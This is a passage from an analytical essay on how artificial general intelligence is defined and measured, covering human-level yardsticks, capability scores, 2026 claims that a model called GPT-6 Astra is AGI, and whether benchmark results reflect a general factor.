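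They regard these machines as unnatural, but they found no satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Requiring the new machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard. Hutter, who helped invent the measure, co-authored the proof that it is subjective.

### General relative to what?

*The Relativity of AGI*, which Angshul Majumdar published in January 2026, builds this dependence into its definition of AGI. An agent is AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that weights them, a performance measure and a resource budget. The agent must also satisfy nine axioms, including breadth, quick learning, transfer from old tasks to new ones, and robustness. The paper derives several limits on AGI from this definition, most of them weaker than they sound.

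Majumdar shows that an agent can count as AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly. Because each distribution has just one task, the proof doesn't show that the agent's status would change between two realistic distributions.

Another theorem is supposed to show that an "arbitrarily small" change in the distribution of tasks can stop an agent from counting as an AGI, provided there is some task it fails. The proof increases the weight on that task until the agent's failure rate exceeds what the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, the proof has to shift more than 5% of the weight, which is not arbitrarily small. A related proof, that no agent can be robust to every kind of change, works only if the definition allows no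 failures at all.

Majumdar also argues that no program could always determine correctly from an agent's code whether the agent is AGI. This follows from Rice's theorem, the result that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what programs do. The argument assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions, that a computer can simulate their interaction, and that some agents are AGI and others aren't. Rice's theorem also implies that no program can always determine whether another program ever adds two numbers wrongly, but engineers still test software. If the list of tasks is finite and running time is capped, a tester could in principle run the agent on all of them.

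Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" unless they specify the tasks and how to evaluate them. That is a fair criticism of many forecasts, but not of the Forecasting Research Institute's, whose definition specifies both.

General intelligence is a coherent concept if it is defined relative to a stated range of tasks, just as speed is coherent although it is relative to a frame of reference. Some comparisons don't depend on how the tasks are weighted. If one system does at least as well as another on every task in the range, and better on some, it ranks higher under any positive weighting. No system has this kind of advantage over another across all computable environments, because Leike and Hutter proved that if a rival beats an agent in one environment, the agent beats the rival in another. Within a limited range, a system can have this advantage,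 and the weights matter only when each system is better at something, as with a person and an AI whose abilities are uneven.

Coherence is an easy standard to meet, though, since even a chess engine is general relative to the set of all chess positions. Anyone who calls a system general therefore also has to justify the range of tasks. The obvious candidate is the tasks that people can do. Whether success on some of them predicts success on the rest is an empirical question that no theorem about all possible problems can settle.

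## Human-level performance as the yardstick

Most definitions of AGI take their range of tasks from what people can do, and most also use human performance as the standard for how well a machine must do them. But "human-level" leaves several choices open, and the same machine can meet the standard under some choices and fail it under others.

### Which people, and with what help

"Human-level" can mean as good as the median adult, the median professional or the best professional. In translation from Finnish into Korean, for example, nearly everyone scores zero, so a machine that produces a few garbled sentences beats the median adult. That machine is still worse than any working translator, and one that beats the median translator may be worse than the best.

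*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), the Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", compares a machine only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English essays, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a framework from the same company, instead proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

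*The Relativity of AGI* argues that people vary too much for "human-level intelligence" to define anything. But testers can state which population they are comparing against, as both DeepMind groups do.

The choice of tools matters too. In *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes a test that gives the machine or a skilled professional the same equipment: a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. This makes sense for testing office work but not for testing memory. As Burnell and colleagues point out, a machine that looks up historical events online has shown only that it can search. Morris and colleagues suggest the right choice may depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person using modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative.

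Time and cost also matter. A system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, even if the fix is the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition caps the cost, but many others don't mention it.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded, among other things, that a good definition should not require a system to have a body or to have been deployed. Their own scheme rates systems on both performance and generality.

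| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
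| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

A separate scale measures how much autonomy people give a system, from a tool to a fully independent agent, so a very capable system could still rank low on it.

The "competent" level is harder to reach than its name suggests, because the comparison group changes with every task. A system would have to match the median radiologist at reading scans, the median tax adviser at giving tax advice and the median Finnish translator at translating. No human is competent at most cognitive tasks in this sense. The gap below this level is also large, because the level beneath it compares systems with unskilled people instead of skilled ones. A system that reached the 40th percentile of skilled adults at everything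 would still be labelled "emerging", like the first ChatGPT.

The scheme is least precise about generality. A system earns a level by reaching the standard on "most" tasks, which could mean 51%, but Morris and colleagues say the required share will probably be very high, though below 100%. They leave open the exact share, the list of tasks, and whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI agents, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Aguilera Briones adds that there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, so both remain tied to a laboratory that builds the systems.

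Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the paper's 2025 update rates AI as "emerging" and not "competent". That rating is little evidence about the AI of 2025, because the update's assessment of language models is still dated September 2023, even though the update renamed Level 4 (originally "Virtuoso").

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

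Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities from the theory and make each worth 10% of the total. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
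| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has rotated | 0% | 4% |
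| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The most striking result is that both models scored zero for memory storage, because neither could retain what it learned from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness by giving models very long inputs, which is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

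Each ability counts for at most 10% of the total. GPT-5 already gets full marks for mathematics, so a later model that proved a famous conjecture would score no higher there. The total therefore measures how far a system falls short of people, but not how far it exceeds them. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not the average person, and plenty of people with degrees would presumably fall short of it. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing measures, including this one, lack robust comparisons with actual human performance.

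The choice of abilities is also debatable. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that a standard list for the theory has 16 broad abilities and the AGI definition leaves out six, including smell, touch and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues say they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs.

The scores are out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. The definition specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model by hand, but two graders may disagree.

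The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, is a co-author. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he says he signed because he supports the attempt to spell out what a mind with human flexibility involves. He thinks economic definitions distract from that question. But he also warns that developers can game benchmarks and that the weights are fairly arbitrary, and he hopes nobody will treat the list as permanent.

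### Adding up a jagged profile

Suppose a system scores 100, 100, 100, 90, 90, 80, 60, 40, 10 and 0 on ten abilities, and 50 counts as human-level. Its average is 67, so it passes a rule based on the average. It also passes a rule that requires human-level performance on most abilities, because it scores above 50 on seven of the ten. But it fails a rule that requires human-level performance on every ability, because its lowest score is 0. A second system that scored 67 on every ability would have the same average and pass all three rules.

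The average also depends on how the abilities are weighted. The first system's average would drop to 55 if its three weakest abilities counted double, and rise to 75 if its three strongest did.

The best rule depends on whether a strength can make up for a weakness. Averaging is appropriate only if it can, which is reasonable to assume for a student's grades but not for a car with a superb engine and no brakes. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile next to the total.

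Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to build the problem into the score. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is

AGIₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula becomes the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores) as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean at −1. As *p* goes to minus infinity, only the lowest score matters. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (published as 57%) to 24%.

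These figures depend on Fourati's odd treatment of zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each one with a millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but a floor of 1% would give the same model about 39%. Fourati also points out that the new scores are close to the models' results on some difficult reasoning tests, such as GPT-5's 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect the percentage of puzzles solved to equal an index of balance across ten abilities.

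No formula can measure how much work remains, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. It also notes that a definition requiring human expert performance at *every* task remains coherent however uneven AI's abilities are. Such a definition avoids the question of how to combine results across tasks, but one persistent weakness could keep an otherwise extraordinary machine from counting as AGI.

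Even a profile of ten scores may miss variation within each ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then get a very similar one wrong, sometimes after a small change in wording. A model could score 90 for reasoning and still have many such failures, and the average is little help to a user who encounters one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the variation makes it hard to assess general-purpose AI with any single metric.

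### What DeepMind changed in 2026

Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote "Levels of AGI", drop the single score and list ten faculties instead. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

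Under this procedure, testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that developers can't train on them. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty and publish the ten percentages as a profile.

This replaces the changing groups of skilled adults in "Levels of AGI" with a single, much less demanding sample for everything. It also drops the rule about "most" tasks. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle with at least some real work. Somebody still has to choose how to weight the tasks within each faculty, but a high score for reasoning can no longer cancel out a low one for memory.

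Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches the abilities of at least half the sample. This isn't quite right, because the system may beat a different half on each faculty. If the ten scores were unrelated, a system just above every median would beat only one person in 1,024 on all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share would be higher, but probably still less than half. The 99th percentile is a safer standard, because at most one person in ten could beat a system at that level on even one faculty.

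So far the framework is a plan for measurement, and its only profiles are of made-up systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to design new tests that would help fill those gaps. The framework also doesn't specify which profile would count as AGI. Burnell and colleagues call for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, even about a system in the 99th percentile across its whole profile.

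### Why people at all?

Better samples and fairer scoring don't answer the objection that people are the wrong standard. Goertzel (2007) disliked the phrase "human level AI" partly because it aimed too low, since people may not be very intelligent compared with other possible minds. He also thought the phrase was poorly defined for a mind radically unlike a human one. *General intelligence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues that the standard can instead be too high. A mind weaker than a person's would fail any human-level test, even if it were far more general than a chimpanzee's. It might be weaker because it lacked the specialized abilities that people evolved for throwing stones and outwitting each other.

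Human-level performance may be a useful yardstick even though it is an arbitrary point on the scale of possible minds. Hendrycks and colleagues defend the comparison because people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a list of human abilities is at least known to work. The other defence is economic, since a machine that can do a job as well as the person now doing it can replace that person. Horsepower is a similar unit. A horse's strength has no special place in physics, but it mattered to mill owners deciding whether to buy a steam engine.

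However, these two defences support different tests. Anyone interested in whether AI can replace workers should measure how well it does actual jobs and at what cost. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. They use "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Burnell and colleagues likewise want tests of real workflows alongside their profiles, and admit that the link between each faculty and practical performance still needs evidence.

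Tests designed for people are most likely to mislead when a machine's score is taken as evidence of wider ability. An employer can learn something from a candidate's bar exam result because people who pass can usually do other legal work too, but a model may pass because it has seen thousands of similar questions. Morris and colleagues warn that many human tests may not be valid for machines, and say that researchers must check this before using them. Keeping the questions private helps guard against memorised answers, but solving new puzzles of a certain kind doesn't show that a machine has the wider ability those puzzles indicate in people.

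The economist Erik Brynjolfsson worries instead about what the comparison encourages. *The Turing Trap* (2022) argues that researchers and companies have concentrated too much on imitating people ever since Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person. Machines that copy what workers do can replace them, which weakens their bargaining power, while machines that do what nobody could do before tend to make workers more valuable. Imitation also limits the gains. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job that existed at the time, they would have had cheap pottery and a lot of leisure, but no vaccines.

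Brynjolfsson is nonetheless a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. His positions are consistent, because someone can measure how close machines are to people without wanting developers to close the gap. But measures tend to become targets. Burnell and colleagues hope their framework will serve as a "practical roadmap", and a company that publishes ten percentage scores has a reason to work on the lowest.

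It is not clear that a human yardstick would push AI towards replacing people. Lasting memory, the biggest gap in GPT-5's profile, would make a model a better substitute for an office worker, but also a better assistant to one. The yardstick probably does more harm by leaving out useful abilities that people lack. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins scores almost nothing on a scale of human faculties, and a laboratory guided only by that scale would have had little reason to build it.

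## The claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

If AGI is a good concept for describing systems, people who agree about what a system can do should usually agree about whether it is AGI. The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a good test of this because the published scores were detailed and people argued mostly about what the scores meant.

### Earlier claims

In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Developers train these models only to predict the next word, but Agüera y Arcas told Musser that doing this well takes a lot of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

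People can lose language and still be able to reason. Some people with brain damage, for example, can't speak but can still play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate the two abilities so cleanly. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, raises a different objection, that a truly intelligent system would learn better than a person after reading far less. Both may be right, since the 2023 argument was about what models can do, and Bach's objection is about how much data they need to do it.

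In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. They reasoned that nobody expects a person to be perfect or to master every field, so nobody should expect it of a machine. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that people who make such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world, which they say has always been central to AGI. Gubrud's 1997 definition, which emphasizes industrial and military work, supports them. But flexibility in the real world also needs a test, because without one it is hard to show either that a model has it or that it doesn't.

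### Brockman, Huang and Marcus

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. At the launch briefing, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Android Authority noted that the company didn't officially call the model AGI.

Brockman was even less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought AI would cross most people's threshold for AGI with Astra, the model before it or the one after it. He was predicting how people will use the word more than measuring what Astra can do.

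Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived, and credited the 100,000 Nvidia chips used in Astra's training, Fortune (2026) reported. He had already made the claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026), though he added that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. If he was right in March, AGI can't have arrived with Astra in September unless he was using a different definition, and he didn't give one in September.

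Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says that the model itself looks like a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that it builds symbolic models of unfamiliar environments, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade. However, he rejected the inference that its most famous score meant it was AGI.

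### The ARC-AGI-3 result

That score came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. When the test launched earlier in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*.

Astra got two very different scores, depending on its *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both set-ups:

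- The *standard* harness works the same way for every company's models. The model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. Astra's best score was 62.7%.
- The *provider adapter* also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. Astra's best score was 99.9%.

The choice of harness greatly affected Astra's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The article also corrects a popular comparison, repeated in TNW's own launch coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model had used the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. The fair comparison is therefore 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still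 a huge improvement.

It isn't obvious which of Astra's scores should be compared with people's. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. But the people who tried the games could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and the adapter gives Astra something similar.

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, taken the median number of actions among those who completed it. In the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI by this kind of measure. The result only partly answers Bach's complaint about learning, because it covers Astra's experience inside each game but not the enormous amount of text it had already read.

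ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It says it is "not claiming" that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

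### Seventy years of tests

On September 10 the AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Some of the older ones are:

- Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation
- the Lovelace Test, in which it must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it
- the coffee test, in which it makes coffee in a stranger's home
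- the robot student test, in which it takes a university degree
- the employment test, in which it does people's jobs as well as they do.

The list also includes psychometric tests, DeepMind's levels, Atari games, driverless cars and automated scientific discovery.

The AGI Society found strong evidence for Astra in some areas and none in others. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer software. Astra scored lower on some other tests of practical work, with 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It also scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, even with tools.

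For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. In a 2025 study of the imitation game by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, for example, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations. Astra is unlikely to do much worse, so the lack of a direct test matters little here. It matters more for the coffee test, because none of the scores above measure how well Astra can control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

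### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus said at the launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the tasks in a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, divide the tasks into three levels of difficulty, apparently as follows:

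- *Ordinary adults:* follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; understand a new novel equally well; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- *Experts:* write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and turn a plain description into more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- *The very best people:* write Pulitzer-level books, write Oscar-level screenplays, make Nobel-level discoveries, and convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

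A panel of judges will decide. They can allow some tailoring of a system to each task, using around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but they can't accept ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which requires a machine to match a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with a list on which several tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint about difficulty is fair, because a system that did all six easier tasks would still need two of the hardest four to reach the required eight, and hardly any person could do eight. But the list comes from a bet that predates the definition, so Marcus didn't make the standard harder in response to Astra.

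The bet also can't show that a system is not AGI. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that success would be strong evidence of generality, and a machine could be as general as most people without being able to write a great novel. Failure on the first four tasks would be much stronger evidence against generality.

Marcus's tally was also a launch-day impression, made without early access to the model. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence about the video game task, though "almost any new video game" covers far more than short puzzles with fixed rules. Days after the launch, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution is a plausible candidate for a Nobel-level discovery. OpenAI also said that Astra had converted the proof into a form that a computer could check, but the task on proofs requires an AI to do this for 20 out of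 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

### One system, several verdicts

Applied to the evidence available in September, the main definitions give different answers:

| What AGI requires | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|
| An open-ended range of abilities, at any level of skill | Yes, but so did earlier language models |
| Matching skilled adults at most cognitive tasks | Unclear, since most of the scores don't compare it with skilled adults |
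| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Matching a well-educated adult on ten separate abilities | Unclear, and partly dependent on what counts as memory |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person | Yes on one set of games, unknown for most skills |
| Making coffee in a stranger's home | Not shown |
| Doing eight of the ten tasks in the bet | Undecided until the judges rule |

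Some of these gaps are missing measurements. Comparing Astra with a sample of professionals would fill in the second row. The fourth row is harder because it depends on what counts as learning. Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept very long inputs as a substitute for long-term memory. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a model stores memories in its parameters or in a file of notes is a detail, as long as it can learn from and adapt to its users.

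The ARC-AGI-3 scores partly support both sides. Astra did far worse when it had only its own notes, so notes aren't yet a full substitute for memory. But it scored almost perfectly once it could also keep its earlier reasoning, without any change to its parameters. Neither score shows whether Astra could learn a job over several months, which an employer would want to know.

### Which system is AGI?

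Whether AGI has arrived also depends on what counts as part of the system. In a third set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. Astra built maze solvers and other tools for each game, and ARC Prize counts the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. That seems right for a comparison with the people ARC Prize tested, who had no such tools, but an employer would care only about what the model and its tools can do together.

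The Navier–Stokes solution raises the same problem on a larger scale. According to OpenAI, as relayed by the AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. So the discovery is evidence of what OpenAI had achieved, but not of whether Astra, the product it released on September 3, was AGI. Brockman's statement that OpenAI had reached AGI could be true even if Astra was not AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter doesn't resolve this, because it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems", in the plural, without saying whether several systems can qualify together.

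### What the scores didn't settle

Most people in this dispute accepted the scores but still reached different verdicts. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is no objection to calling Astra AGI, since most definitions don't require a machine to do what people can't. The second might be an objection, but only if AGI requires creativity.

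Under Chalmers's test, which here means banning the word "AGI", Brockman's claim that a threshold is close and Huang's claim that it is behind us mean very little, because neither man specified the threshold. Marcus's main doubt still makes sense without the word. He thinks the key question is how robust Astra's abilities are, and he expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world and the best results where answers are easy to check. People can investigate this by giving Astra messy work and counting its mistakes. They would learn a lot about what it can do, but would still have to decide how many mistakes an AGI is allowed to make.

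## Whether generality predicts what AI systems can do

People who agreed about Astra's scores still disagreed about whether it was AGI, so the concept didn't describe the model very well. It might be more useful for prediction. An employer or a regulator can test a model on only a few of the thousands of tasks that people might give it. If a model's abilities rise and fall together, they could use a single number for general capability to predict a lot about its performance on the untested tasks. If they don't, calling one model "more general" than another only summarises their results on the tests both have already taken.

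### How a general factor works

Psychologists asked this question about people first. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a general ability to explain why people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says that a single dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

One way to find such a dimension is to look for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from one test-taker to the next. Statisticians call this the first principal component. Suppose that many models take four tests and that every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7. If each test is rescaled to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 4. The tests are interchangeable, so the first component weights them equally, and its variance is

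1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1

Adding a test's own variance (1) to its correlations with the other three tests (0.7 each) gives 3.1. The first component therefore accounts for 3.1 / 4, or 77.5%, of the variance. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for only 25%.

But the 77.5% figure describes tests the models have already taken, and predicting scores on a fifth test is harder. If the fifth test also has a correlation of 0.7 with each of the others, the first component accounts for about 63% of the variance in its scores. If the correlation is only 0.2, the component accounts for 5%. So a general factor predicts performance on a new task well only if that task correlates with the old ones about as strongly as they correlate with each other.

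### What the benchmarks show

Early studies of language models disagreed about how many dimensions of capability there were. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an earlier paper by Burnell and other colleagues, applied a similar method to 29 models and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. But comprehension was correlated with both reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43), according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

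Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, 591 models on 12 tests, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). One general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence. Krakauer reports that they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

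These studies all summarise existing scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) also made predictions. It found that a few dimensions described the performance of about 100 public models, and that model families differed only in how efficiently they turned computing power into capability. Simple tests accurately predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal. This is better evidence for generality than a high percentage of variance explained, because the agent tasks were of a different kind from the tests.

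Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch uses the results of models tested on several to work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. A model gets a higher score for doing well on harder benchmarks.

In a smaller set of benchmarks with enough models in common, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another maths test.

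Models also differ in ways that the general dimension doesn't capture. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component accounts for about half the variance across a larger and more varied set of benchmarks. The second component, which is only borderline significant, separates models that are better at agentic tasks from those that are better at vision and advanced maths. A colleague of the author recognised it as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

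Similar differences appear among the models of autumn 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Fable leads on software by 167 to 164, while Astra scores 170 in maths. Anyone who chose a programming assistant by the overall index would therefore have picked the slightly weaker one. The index is more useful for comparing models that are years apart than for comparing close rivals.

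### Why scores rise together

Release dates could explain why models' scores on different benchmarks correlate, just as age explains why children with bigger feet know more words. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates will show higher correlations for this reason. For example, a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then subtracted from each score the value that a linear trend predicted for the model's release date, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variance. So release date isn't the whole explanation. But two models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and training budget, and the 2023 study by Burnell found a correlation of 0.70 between comprehension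 and the logarithm of a model's size.

Krakauer also argues that models have begun to specialise, so the general factor is weakening. In his data, its share of the variance fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024. He acknowledges that the later figure comes from only four models. Four models can't produce more than three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

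He also finds that once he subtracts the general factor, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks have negative correlations, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces nearly all of this effect, so it is weak evidence of trade-offs. If the five benchmarks were equally related, every remaining correlation would be exactly −0.25. The two pairs that stayed clearly positive, hard maths with hard science questions and school arithmetic with coding, are more informative. They suggest smaller clusters of ability beneath the general factor.

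Even a very strong general factor wouldn't prove that there is a single general ability. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation for people's scores. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 700 of them. Any two tests will share about 490 skills, or 70% of the skills each one uses, so the correlation between them will be about 0.7, as in the example above, even though there is no general ability.

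Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become outstanding at mathematics as a result.

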